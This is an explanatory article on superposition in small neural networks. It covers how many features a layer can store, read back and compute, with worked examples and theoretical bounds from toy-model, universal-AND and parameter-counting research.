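# How many features a small neural network can represent and compute, and whether decomposing its weights recovers them

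## Storing more features than neurons: the idea and its 2022 toy model

In artificial neural networks, superposition means storing more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or a value computed from such properties, that the network represents as a number, such as whether a text is in French or how sharply a line curves at some point in an image. The idea comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internals. That work would be far easier if each neuron represented one feature. Some neurons do, but many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is a leading explanation of why.

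Since 2022 researchers have pursued two questions about networks that store more features than they have neurons. The first is how many features a layer of a given size can hold, and how many new ones it can compute from them. The second is whether those features and computations can be recovered from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Several recent methods split the weights into a sum of parts, each meant to carry out one computation. It is far from obvious that this can work when the computations share neurons. Much of the evidence on both questions comes from very small networks, because researchers choose the features in them and so know what a right answer looks like.

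### Neurons, directions and interference

Most of these small networks have a single hidden layer. The input is a list of m numbers, one per feature. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, called an encoder weight, and adds up the products, often with a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A second set of weights, the decoder weights, combines the neurons' outputs into the network's output. The number of neurons, n, is the width of the layer.

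On any given input the n neurons put out n numbers, the layer's activations, and it helps to picture these as one arrow in a space of n dimensions. In the standard picture each feature has its own direction w in that space, and the activations h are the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value x of its feature:

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

Researchers call this a linear representation. The activations are a linear function of the feature values, but the features may be complicated functions of the raw input.

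A readout recovers a feature's value from the activations. It is usually linear too, multiplying each activation by a fixed number and adding the results. If feature i has the readout direction rᵢ, the readout gives ⟨rᵢ, wᵢ⟩xᵢ plus the sum of ⟨rᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ over all other features j. The angle brackets mean the inner product, which is zero for perpendicular directions and grows as they line up. The xᵢ term is the wanted value, and the rest is interference, the error that other active features cause. If there are no more features than neurons, the features can have perpendicular directions, which eliminates interference. But n dimensions have room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer has more features than neurons, some of their directions must overlap.

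Superposition requires feature directions to overlap, and a neuron that responds to several features does not prove that they do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

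Sparsity makes overlap tolerable. Most features are absent from most inputs. For example, a language model may represent a minor public figure who is mentioned in fewer than one in a million words. Two features that are rarely active together rarely interfere with each other's readout. Theorists express sparsity either as k, the largest number of features active at once, or as p, the probability that any one feature is active.

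A layer can store features, make them available to be read back, and compute new ones, and discussions of capacity easily confuse the three. Storing features means only that their values leave a distinguishable trace in the activations. How many can be read back depends on the kind of readout. Computing new features, such as whether two stored properties are both present, takes much more capacity than storing features.

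### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, which shows how much depends on the readout. It has two features and a layer with one dimension. Each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. One feature has the direction +1 and the other −1, so the layer holds the single number h = x₁ − x₂.

We can read x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h). If neither feature is active, h is 0 and both readouts are correctly 0. If only x₁ is active, h is 1 and the readouts are 1 and 0, which is also correct. The readouts are likewise correct if only x₂ is active. The scheme fails only when both features are active, because they cancel, leaving h and both readouts at 0. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error on each feature is p².

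The usual yardstick for such a readout is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains: 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A feature of this kind has variance p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.75 at p = 0.2, about 0.95 at p = 0.05, and about 0.99 at p = 0.01. As the features become rarer, one dimension comes arbitrarily close to representing two of them perfectly.

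A linear readout can explain at most half the variance of x₁, however sparse the features are. It can only rescale h and add a constant, so its best R² is the squared correlation between x₁ and h. Their covariance is p(1 − p) and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p), so the squared correlation is 1/2 for every p. Without the ReLU, every appearance of x₂ pushes the estimate of x₁ the wrong way. Rarer features make that error less frequent, but they reduce the variance of x₁ in the same proportion.

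Sharing the dimension gives a total error of 2p². Giving it to x₁ alone and outputting 0 for x₂ gives a total error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. A somewhat fairer comparison is with outputting the average of x₂ instead of 0, which lowers the error without sharing to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to p = 1/3.

A poor score for a feature on a linear probe, which is a linear readout fitted to a network's activations, does not show that the feature is missing.

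Better decoding also has limits. Suppose three feature directions are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. When one feature is active, the readouts for the other two are negative, the ReLU sets them to zero, and recovery is exact. When two are equally active, each reads at half its true value. When all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero. The activations are then the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

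### What the toy model learned

Training finds arrangements like these without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated this with about the simplest network that could show it. The network squeezes m features into n dimensions and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

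Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature, and the transpose of W is the readout. In the artificial input, each feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The hidden layer has no ReLU in this version, so the model tests only storage and readout.

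Elhage and colleagues also trained the same model without the output ReLU. Given 20 features of declining importance and 5 dimensions, this linear model stores the 5 most important features at right angles and leaves out the other 15, however sparse the inputs are, because the interference from an extra feature always outweighs its benefit in a linear model. The model with the ReLU does the same when inputs are dense. As the features become sparse, it starts to store more than 5, first by pairing less important features in exactly opposite directions (as in the one-dimensional example), and later in other shapes that gradually include the important features as well.

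With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. When all five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, and the other pairs about −0.81. A single active feature with value 1 therefore produces a readout of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two, before the bias and ReLU. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, and a slightly negative bias reduces the small positive ones. The bias also reduces the active feature's own readout, so the network makes all its directions slightly longer to compensate.

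This works only for sparse features because of how the loss is weighted. The total loss is the sum of the losses on inputs with no active feature, with one, with two and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. If each of five features is active 5% of the time, nine in ten of the non-empty inputs have exactly one active feature. On those inputs, negative interference adds no loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. Inputs on which active features interfere with each other are too rare to outweigh the benefit of storing all five.

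Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets. This is the squared length of the feature's vector, divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the features' vectors onto its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/2. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. As sparsity changed, the best arrangement switched abruptly from one shape to another. The researchers expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but suspected that much of this geometry was specific to the toy model.

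Later work at a larger scale supports that caution. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow layers, some features got a direction of ordinary length and the rest got one of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Even these layers stored more features than they had dimensions. Wider layers stored more features, until every feature had a direction. The width at which this happened grew roughly as the number of active features times the logarithm of (all features ÷ active features). Guo and colleagues explained these results by treating the overlaps between stored directions as random noise, as small as that many directions in that many dimensions allow, rather than by using pentagons. Their predictions matched the trained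 networks closely.

### The width that each kind of readout needs

Mathematicians had most of the tools for the general question before anyone asked it about neural networks. The simplest version asks only how many directions fit into n dimensions if each pair may overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument with explicit constants. Pick m directions at random by setting every coordinate to +1/√n or −1/√n. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−nμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so a width of

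n = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

keeps every overlap below μ with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million directions, overlaps under 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure, about 6,450 neurons are enough. For ten billion directions, about 10,130 are enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width. All that this assumes is a fixed tolerance for pairwise overlap, and all that it guarantees is room for the directions. It does not yet promise that anyone can read the features when several are active together.

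To count features as readable, Garg and colleagues require one fixed linear readout per feature that returns its value to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. The readouts of inactive features must therefore stay within ε of zero. If no overlap exceeds μ, the interference from k active features is at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula above gives a sufficient width of order k² log m/ε². The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the sufficient width grows with the square of the number active at once.

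In compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that rest only on pairwise overlap need about k² measurements. *Lossless Analog Compression* (2018) describes this long-known limit, called the "square-root bottleneck". It applies only to that method of proof, and other guarantees avoid it. It also doesn't rule out schemes in which a feature's readout direction differs from its storage direction. Garg and colleagues construct one in which the two are almost perpendicular and all the storage directions nearly coincide. Such schemes need only keep each readout direction nearly perpendicular to the storage directions of the other features.

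Their main theorem shows that none of this freedom helps much. For a fixed error, any linear scheme needs a width of order at least (k²/log k)·log(m/k) when m is large compared with k. The proof begins with an m-by-m table of the inner products between every readout direction and every storage direction. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed n, since everything passes through n neurons. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has high rank. So if n is too small, every sizeable group of features contains a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. Turán's theorem, a classical result on graphs, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some single readout to receive interference this large from 2k different features. For at least k of them, the interference has the same sign, so when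 those k features are active together, the readout's error exceeds ε.

The same bound holds for features that are either true or false, even if the readout can add a bias and a ReLU. This is consistent with the one-dimensional example, where the ReLU was essential, because the two results use different standards. The example uses average error, so a rare failure matters little. The theorem requires the readout to succeed on every permitted input, including the one where both features are active and the ReLU readout fails.

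The required width changes a good deal if the guarantee need not hold for every input. Interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so a typical sum of k of them grows like √k rather than k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that, for any one fixed set of active features, a width of order k log m is enough for linear readout with high probability. This figure is probably more relevant to a trained network's ordinary behaviour, because the network's loss is an average over the particular inputs it receives. The quadratic figure applies when rare bad combinations of features matter.

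The remaining option is to give up linear readout but still require recovery of every sparse input. Basis pursuit picks, from all the lists of feature values that would have produced the observed activations, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With a suitable encoder (a random one works with high probability), it recovers every k-sparse input exactly from a width of order k log(m/k). *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) shows that this rate is the best possible for methods that must also handle inputs that are only approximately sparse.

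The two formulas give the following values for a million features. Both omit constant factors, so comparing the values in each column is more informative than any single value.

| Features active at once (k) | One linear readout, every input: k² ln m | Sparse optimization: k ln(m/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 350 | 60 |
| 20 | 5,500 | 220 |
| 50 | 35,000 | 500 |

Sparse optimization is a search, which the next layer of a network cannot run in its single step of taking weighted sums and applying a ReLU to each. A layer may therefore hold features that an outside analyst with a good algorithm could extract but that the network's own next layer could not reliably use. Analysts who rely on linear tools can also fail to recover these features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that recovering features under superposition requires sparse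 nonlinear inference, and that this is why linear probes fail on new combinations of familiar features.

The toy model of Guo and colleagues reached full storage at a width that has the same form as the sparse-optimization bound, though its readout is only a linear step followed by a ReLU. This result does not conflict with the quadratic theorem either, because training minimized the average error over random inputs and guaranteed nothing about the worst inputs.

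### Absolute values: a first trained case of shared computation

Even the linear results that allow exponentially many features do not account for the limits of the next layer. Garg and colleagues point out that each neuron in that layer provides only one linear readout. The layer therefore cannot extract exponentially many features one by one, so a network that benefits from storing them must compute with them while they are still in superposition.

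Elhage and colleagues tested whether a small network could learn to do this. Copying features was no use as a test. When they put a ReLU on the hidden layer of the copying model, the network worked around it wherever it could, for instance by setting the biases so high that every neuron stayed in the positive range, where a ReLU changes nothing. They needed a task that is impossible without the hidden ReLU, and chose the absolute value. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1, and the network must output |x| for every feature:

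h = ReLU(W₁x), y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The two matrices can now differ. One obvious solution computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative. With 3 features and 6 neurons, the trained network does exactly this.

The informative case has 100 features of declining importance and 40 neurons, enough to compute the absolute values of only 20 features at two neurons each. On dense inputs, every neuron served one feature. Once the features were sparse enough, neurons began to serve several, and the network produced usable approximations of more than 20 absolute values. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one feature each, while others served a thorough mix of features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few minor ones. Interpretability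 researchers had described similar neurons in real language models, with strong activations that make sense and weak ones that do not.

One network with only a little sharing kept interference under control by combining unequal weights with a correcting neuron. Suppose a neuron has encoder weights of 2 for feature A and −1/2 for feature B, and decoder weights of 1/2 to the output for A and 2 to the output for B. When B alone is −1, the neuron puts out 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 1/4 to A's. When A alone is 1, the neuron puts out 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but 4 to B's, which should be 0. The unequal weights therefore limit the interference with A but increase the interference with B. Another neuron corrects this by pushing B's output strongly down exactly when A would have raised it. The sum becomes negative, and the ReLU at the output sets it to zero.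 The pentagon also uses the ReLU to remove negative interference, but here the network is computing something as well.

This led Elhage and colleagues to hypothesize that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger and sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron. The hypothesis has shaped much of the later work, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because it tests only one function of a single feature, repeated many times. The researchers based their explanation of the mechanism on one network and had to guess about a few of its weights. They also could not determine how much extra computation the sharing made possible. They could produce sharing only by making the inputs sparser, which changes the task, so the losses before and after are not comparable.

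## Computing every pairwise AND with few neurons, 2024

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. They answered with mathematical constructions instead of training runs. Measuring how much extra computation shared neurons make possible requires a task like this one, which can be scaled up without becoming a different task and has the same standard of success at every size.

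### The universal AND task

In the task that Hänni and colleagues call the universal AND, one layer of n ReLU neurons must produce activations from which a linear readout can recover the AND of any pair of input features. The input has m features, each 0 or 1, and at most k of them are 1. The AND of two features is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

One neuron per pair is enough, because ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) is exactly the AND of xᵢ and xⱼ. A thousand features would then need 499,500 neurons.

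As in the work of Garg and colleagues on linear readouts, the readout for every pair must be within ε of the correct answer on every permitted input. The task requires nonlinear computation only if ε is below 1/4. With no hidden neurons, the readout (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2 − 1/4 gives −1/4, 1/4 or 3/4 when neither, one or both features are active, so it is always 1/4 away from the AND. No linear readout of the inputs does better in the worst case, because its values for "neither" and "both" must have the same sum as its values for "only i" and "only j", whereas the correct answers sum to 1 and 0.

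Interpretability researchers often use a weaker standard, linear separability, which requires only that the readout be higher whenever the feature is present than whenever it is absent. Hänni and colleagues reject it because the gap may be arbitrarily small, and a ReLU layer, being continuous, can't turn such a gap into a clean 0 and 1. They also claim that for some pairs of separable features, no ReLU layer makes their AND separable, but their example does not support this. Its features are "x is positive" and "y is positive", for two numbers between −1 and 1. The smaller of the two numbers is positive exactly when both are, and three ReLU neurons can compute it.

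In this task, network size is measured by the number of neurons, leaving out the readouts, even though there is one for every pair. Newgas (2025), who later trained networks on the task in *Compressed Computation*, treats the readout as a stand-in for something more realistic, such as a single probe or a later layer that needs many of the ANDs.

### Neurons that read random subsets

The construction sets each weight from an input to a neuron at random, to 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and gives every neuron a bias of −1. Each neuron counts the active inputs in its own random subset and subtracts 1. It outputs 0 if at most one of them is active, 1 if two are, 2 if three are, and so on. The readout for the AND of features i and j is the average output of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

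If i and j are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, so the readout is never too low. All errors make the readout too high, and they come from other active inputs that lie in the same subsets.

With 100 inputs, 400 neurons and q = 0.2, each neuron has about 20 inputs in its subset, and each of the 4,950 pairs has about 400 × 0.2² = 16 neurons whose subsets include both inputs. Using a separate neuron for each pair would take about twelve times as many neurons.

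With one active input, no neuron contains more than one active input, so every readout is exactly 0. With two active inputs, A and B, the readout for the pair AB is exactly 1. The readout for AC should be 0, but a fifth of the neurons that contain A and C also contain B and output 1, so the expected readout is 0.2. For a pair CD with neither input active, a neuron must also contain both A and B to fire, so the expected readout is 0.2² = 0.04.

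A third active input makes the readouts less accurate. If A, B and C are active, the expected readout for AB is 1.2. For a pair with one active member, such as AD, it is 0.4, and there are 291 such pairs. For a pair with no active member, it is about 0.11. With k active inputs, the expected readout is 1 + (k − 2)q for a pair with both members active and (k − 1)q for a pair with one. With four active inputs, a pair with one active member has an expected readout of 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0.

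Individual networks vary around these averages. If a pair has exactly 16 neurons, the share of those neurons that contain a given third feature has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the share is at least half in about one case in 140. The following table shows how both kinds of error change with q, with the layer fixed at 400 neurons. The false readings are for pairs with one active member, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation.

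| Connection probability q | Neurons per pair | Pairs with no neuron | False reading, two active inputs | False reading, three active inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | about 1,800 | 0.05 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | about 90 | 0.10 ± 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0 | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 0 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.80 |

Sparse connections keep the average error low but leave too few neurons per pair, so the readouts become erratic and some pairs get no neurons at all. Dense connections make the readouts steady but raise the average error. Reducing both errors requires more neurons. With 40,000 neurons, q can fall to 0.02 while each pair keeps its 16 neurons, and the average false reading with two active inputs falls to 0.02.

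These averages don't depend on the number of inputs. The same 40,000 neurons could handle 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs, with the same average errors. Having more pairs only makes it more likely that some pair will have too few neurons connected to both of its inputs. With these numbers, about six of the 50 million pairs would have none.

### Why the width grows so slowly

The proof removes the unlucky cases by giving each pair somewhat more neurons as m grows. Hänni and colleagues set q = log²m/√n, so that each pair has about log⁴m neurons. For a fixed k, the readout error is then at most of order log⁴m/√n, and a width of order

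n = log⁸m / ε²

keeps it below ε. The chance that the random weights fail on any one input falls faster than any power of m. There are fewer than about mᵏ permitted inputs, so some choice of weights must work for all of them at once. The width is polylogarithmic in m, meaning that it grows only as a power of the logarithm, while the number of ANDs grows as m².

This describes a rate of growth and is no guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues note that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million inputs, which is still fewer than the 500 billion neurons needed with one per pair. But for a thousand inputs, the formula gives nearly 100 million neurons, about 200 times as many as one per pair. In the small example with 100 inputs and 400 neurons, the formula for the probability q gives a value above 1. That example works as well as it does because its outputs can contain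 errors that the theorem rules out.

### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far every input has had its own axis, but inside a network the features would usually arrive in superposition. Hänni and colleagues therefore first read each feature with its own direction, which gives its value plus some interference, and then feed these readings to the random-subset layer. Both steps are linear up to the ReLU, so a single weight matrix can do both.

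Their paper gives two different widths for this case. Up to logarithmic factors, the abstract and the caption of the opening diagram give m^(2/3), while the theorems in the main text and appendix give √m. For a million features, these widths are roughly 10,000 and 1,000 neurons. The exponent 2/3 also appears in a theorem about deep circuits. Shi and colleagues follow the theorems, reporting √m for a single layer and the exponent 2/3 for deep circuits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also associate the exponent 2/3 with networks with many layers.

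The paper gives little support for the width of √m. The sketch in the main text ends with the remark that careful tracking of the errors gives this width. The appendix derives it in one sentence from a theorem about selected pairs, without checking that the theorem's condition on interference holds.

A rough estimate suggests an exponent of 2/3 for the construction as described. Each neuron has about qm features in its subset. An active feature outside the subset should contribute nothing, but it leaks into each of the qm readings with a random sign and a size of about 1/√n. These leaks add up to about √(qm/n), which is about √m/n^(3/4) because q is about 1/√n. This total stays small only if the width n is well above m^(2/3). At a width of √m, the leak would grow with the size of the network and exceed the count.

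The smaller width may still be achievable with dense random weights. Hänni and colleagues show later in the same paper that these also make the ANDs readable. Every feature influences every neuron in such a layer, so there are no outside features to leak in. If exactly k features are active, this version allows m to be any fixed power of n, including n² and higher powers. The paper is therefore best read as supporting a width of m^(2/3) through its random-subset construction, and widths of √m or less through its theorem about random weights. Neither width breaks the limit that Adler and Shavit found by counting parameters, because that limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs.

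The goal here is to use few neurons. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a related task in which every pair has its own threshold unit, and measured how wide the stored vector must be. When m is very large compared with k, the required width is between 2 and 16 times k log m, depending on the threshold and the standard of correctness. With the threshold halfway between the readings for one and two active members, the constant is 16 if the expected number of wrong outputs must vanish, and 8 if all outputs must merely be correct together with high probability. The first standard requires more width because the units share the same stored features, so a rare bad draw produces many errors at once and raises the expected number. Raising the threshold divides both constants by four, because it gives more of the margin to pairs with one active member, which greatly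 outnumber pairs with two.

### Errors that build up, and layers that remove them

A single layer can also compute the AND of three features if the bias is −2 and the readout averages the neurons connected to all three. Any small Boolean circuit equals a sum of ANDs of various sizes, some with negative coefficients, so one layer can in principle compute it. But larger ANDs need denser connections. To give each triple 16 of the 400 neurons, q has to rise from 0.2 to 0.34, and one stray active input then adds 0.34 to a wrong reading. The size of the largest AND also doubles with each layer of the circuit, so the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

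Giving each layer of the circuit its own layer in the network is more efficient. Pairwise ANDs are enough for this because the other two-input gates can be computed from them and the inputs. For example, "A or B" is A + B − AND(A, B), and "exactly one of A and B" is A + B − 2·AND(A, B).

Errors carry over from each layer to the next, and each layer adds its own. If every layer doubled the error, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.64 after six layers. According to Adler and Shavit, this accumulation limited the first version of the work, by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, to single layers.

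Better readouts cannot solve the problem, because some interference is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the standard bound for m features in n dimensions. If each linear readout returns 1 for its own feature, the average squared interference from another feature is at least (m − n)/(n(m − 1)). When m is much larger than n, this is about 1/n, so the typical interference is about 1/√n. They also point out that checking whether each reading is above or below 1/2 can still give the right answer for every feature. A network can therefore remove the interference if it can round its readings to 0 or 1.

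The error-correction layer of Hänni and colleagues corrects accumulated errors in three steps. It first assigns each feature a new random set of units, choosing each unit with probability 1/√(nk) and giving the connection a random sign. Each unit then adds up the signed readings of its features. Without errors the sum would be a whole number, since every feature is 0 or 1. Finally, the unit rounds its sum to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. The rounding uses a staircase function made of eight ReLUs, which is flat within 1/3 of each whole number, so it completely removes any accumulated error below 1/3.

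Suppose the layer has a million units and carries two million features, of which at most four are active. Each feature then has about 500 units, and each unit takes in about 1,000 features. If the incoming readings are off by 0.003 with random signs, the error in a sum is about 0.003 × √1,000, or 0.09, and rounding nearly always succeeds. The remaining error comes from overlap between the new sets. Two given features share a unit about a quarter of the time, and each shared unit shifts a reading by 1/500. So if rounding worked, the layer resets the error to roughly 0.002, whatever it was before.

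With a billion features in the same layer, each unit would take in 500,000 of them, and the errors would come to about 2, so rounding would fail. In general, the error in a sum is about ε√(m/√(nk)). For a fixed k and readings that are off by 1/√n, this is √m/n^(3/4), the same as the leak in the AND layer, and it stays small only while m is below n^1.5. The eight ReLUs per unit count as a constant in the theory, but in this example they add up to eight million neurons for two million features, so only much larger layers would save neurons.

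Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to emulate circuits. Their most general claim is that a network with 2L layers and a width of order m^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can emulate a circuit with L layers of m gates each. A network of width n can therefore emulate circuits of width about n^1.5 when k is fixed. L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The claim covers all but a negligible fraction of the inputs on which at most k values are active in each layer of the circuit. This condition rules out a plain NOT of a rare feature, because its output would nearly always be 1.

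Some parts of this result are better supported than others. The argument for the random-subset layer on inputs with their own axes is simple enough to check by hand, and the appendix works through the correction layer in detail. The proof for AND layers that compute selected pairs requires splitting the set of pairs into well-balanced groups. The appendix states that this is possible by induction but doesn't give the argument. The combined theorem about deep circuits has only a three-sentence sketch in the paper, and Shi and colleagues likewise describe it as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The n^1.5 figure is plausible because it follows directly from the rounding calculation, but it doesn't yet have a complete published proof.

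Hänni and colleagues also cite weak evidence that real networks correct errors. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, often leave its output almost unchanged. Rounding would have this effect, but so could other mechanisms.

### Random layers make the ANDs readable too

Hänni and colleagues also show that a layer with no biases and random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, almost always makes the ANDs readable. When each input feature has its own axis, the required width is again of order 1/ε² times a power of log m. The readout for features i and j adds a neuron's output if its weights for the two features have the same sign, subtracts it if they have opposite signs, and then rescales the total.

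Suppose i is active and j is not. The weight from j has no effect on any neuron's output, but its sign still determines whether that output counts as positive or negative. About half the outputs count each way, so they cancel. If both features are active, neurons whose two weights have the same sign receive a strongly positive or strongly negative sum. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, which leaves an average output of 0.80 across these neurons when the weights have a standard deviation of 1. Where the signs differ, the two weights partly cancel and the average output is 0.33. The signed average over all neurons is about 0.23, and dividing by this number gives a readout of 1.

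When two inputs are active, these readouts from a random layer of 400 neurons scatter around the correct values by about 0.21. The random-subset layer of the same size has errors about as large on pairs with one active input, but much smaller errors on pairs with no active inputs.

The readout depends on how many inputs are active. A third active input lowers the signed average from 0.23 to about 0.17, so a readout scaled for two active inputs would return 0.72 for a true AND. For inputs in superposition, the theorem therefore assumes that all input vectors have nearly the same length. If the number of active features varies, two extra layers can first bring the vectors to a common length.

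Adler and Shavit call this result important and elegant, and take it as a sign that such constructions may arise in real networks. Training would not have to create the ANDs, since they are present in a readable form from the start. Researchers often take the success of a linear probe fitted to a network's activations as a sign that the network represents a property. The result weakens this kind of evidence, because a suitable probe could recover the AND of two arbitrary features from a wide, untrained layer, which cannot have learned to use it.

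Hänni and colleagues think this may explain a puzzle that Sam Marks described in 2024. He found that linear probes on language models could often detect whether exactly one of two unrelated properties was present, although the models had no obvious reason to compute such combinations. "Exactly one" is a weighted sum of the two properties and their AND, so a linear probe can read it if all three are readable. In their view, even a direction that explains 80% of the variance of a concept may be weak evidence that the model uses it. They are also cautious about sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for rewriting activations as sums of a few learned directions, because some of those directions may play no part in later computation.

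The theorem's readout is built from the weights, and Shi and colleagues note that a probe fitted to a limited number of examples is not guaranteed to find the same readout. The theorem therefore does not cast doubt on every successful probe. To establish that a network uses an AND, researchers have to change the activations along its readout direction and check whether the later layers behave differently.

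## The first upper limit: counting the bits in the weights, 2024 to 2026

Hänni and colleagues showed that a layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons, but they set no upper limit on how many. Adler and Shavit proved the first such limit in 2024 and published a revised version at ICLR in 2026. They showed that a network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers can compute at most about n²/log n features if it must be able to compute any list of features. The number of features it can store without computing them can grow exponentially with n. The proof counts how many different networks a given number of bits can describe.

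### Telling the orderings apart

Suppose a network has m′ numbered outputs, and each must compute the AND of a different pair from a fixed list of m′ pairs. There are m′! ways to assign the pairs to the outputs (m′! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to m′), and each assignment is a different function. We can tell which function a network computes by activating both members of each pair, one pair at a time, and seeing which output becomes 1.

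Adler and Shavit require a single architecture to realize every one of these assignments. The architecture fixes the number of layers, their width and the way to read the outputs, so only the weights can differ between assignments. Different assignments therefore need different weights. Since B bits can take only 2^B values, the weights must contain at least

log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′

bits. For 1,000 outputs this is about 8,530 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that means about 1,070 weights, or one square matrix of width 33. The table compares this floor with the width that the formula of Garg and colleagues gives for storing the same number of features along random directions, with overlaps under 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure.

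| Outputs (m′) | Bits | Weights of 8 bits | Width of one square matrix | Width that suffices for storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 1,070 | 33 | 3,680 |
| 1 million | 18.5 million | 2.3 million | 1,520 | 6,450 |
| 10 billion | 318 billion | 40 billion | 199,000 | 10,130 |

The storage width is larger than the computation floor in the first two rows, but that doesn't mean storage needs more neurons than computation. The storage width comes from a working construction with a strict tolerance, while the floor only rules out smaller networks. A real network will need more neurons than the floor, because most settings of its weights compute none of the requested functions. The growth rates matter more than these early rows: the floor grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of outputs, while the storage width grows only with its logarithm. By ten billion features,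 the floor is about twenty times the storage width.

The limit applies to most assignments but not all, because a designer could reserve a very short description for one ordering. There are few short descriptions, though, so fewer than one ordering in a thousand can have a description more than 10 bits below the floor.

Real networks make mistakes, and if a network may be wrong on some inputs, the same weights can serve for two orderings that differ only by swapping two outputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count only a set of orderings in which any two disagree on more than twice the permitted share of mistakes. As with an error-correcting code, a network's behaviour is then closer to its own ordering than to any other in the set, wherever the mistakes fall. If δ is the permitted share of mistakes, the set can contain at least ((1 − 2δ)m′)! orderings. With 1,000 outputs and mistakes allowed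 on a tenth of the inputs, this is 800!, which still requires about 6,570 bits and a width of 29, compared with 33 when no mistakes are allowed.

Mistakes have to be counted on the right inputs. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 possible pairs. A network that should compute the AND of 1,000 of those pairs, but always outputs 0, is still right on 99.8% of the inputs with two active features. Adler and Shavit avoid this problem by testing only the m′ inputs that activate one of the listed pairs.

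A co-author of the paper by Hänni and colleagues wrote about the result in *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*. The co-author called the basic counting argument arguably "obvious", but had expected the version with noise to be easy too and was impressed by how much work it took. The co-author had not checked the proofs, and the post misstates the lower bound as √(m/log m). The correct width is of order √(m′ log m′), which follows from comparing the number of weights, n², with m′ log m′ bits.

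The same limit holds for rearranging stored features in any requested order, which involves no computation in the usual sense. The limit therefore comes from having to specify which inputs go to which output, not from the AND itself.

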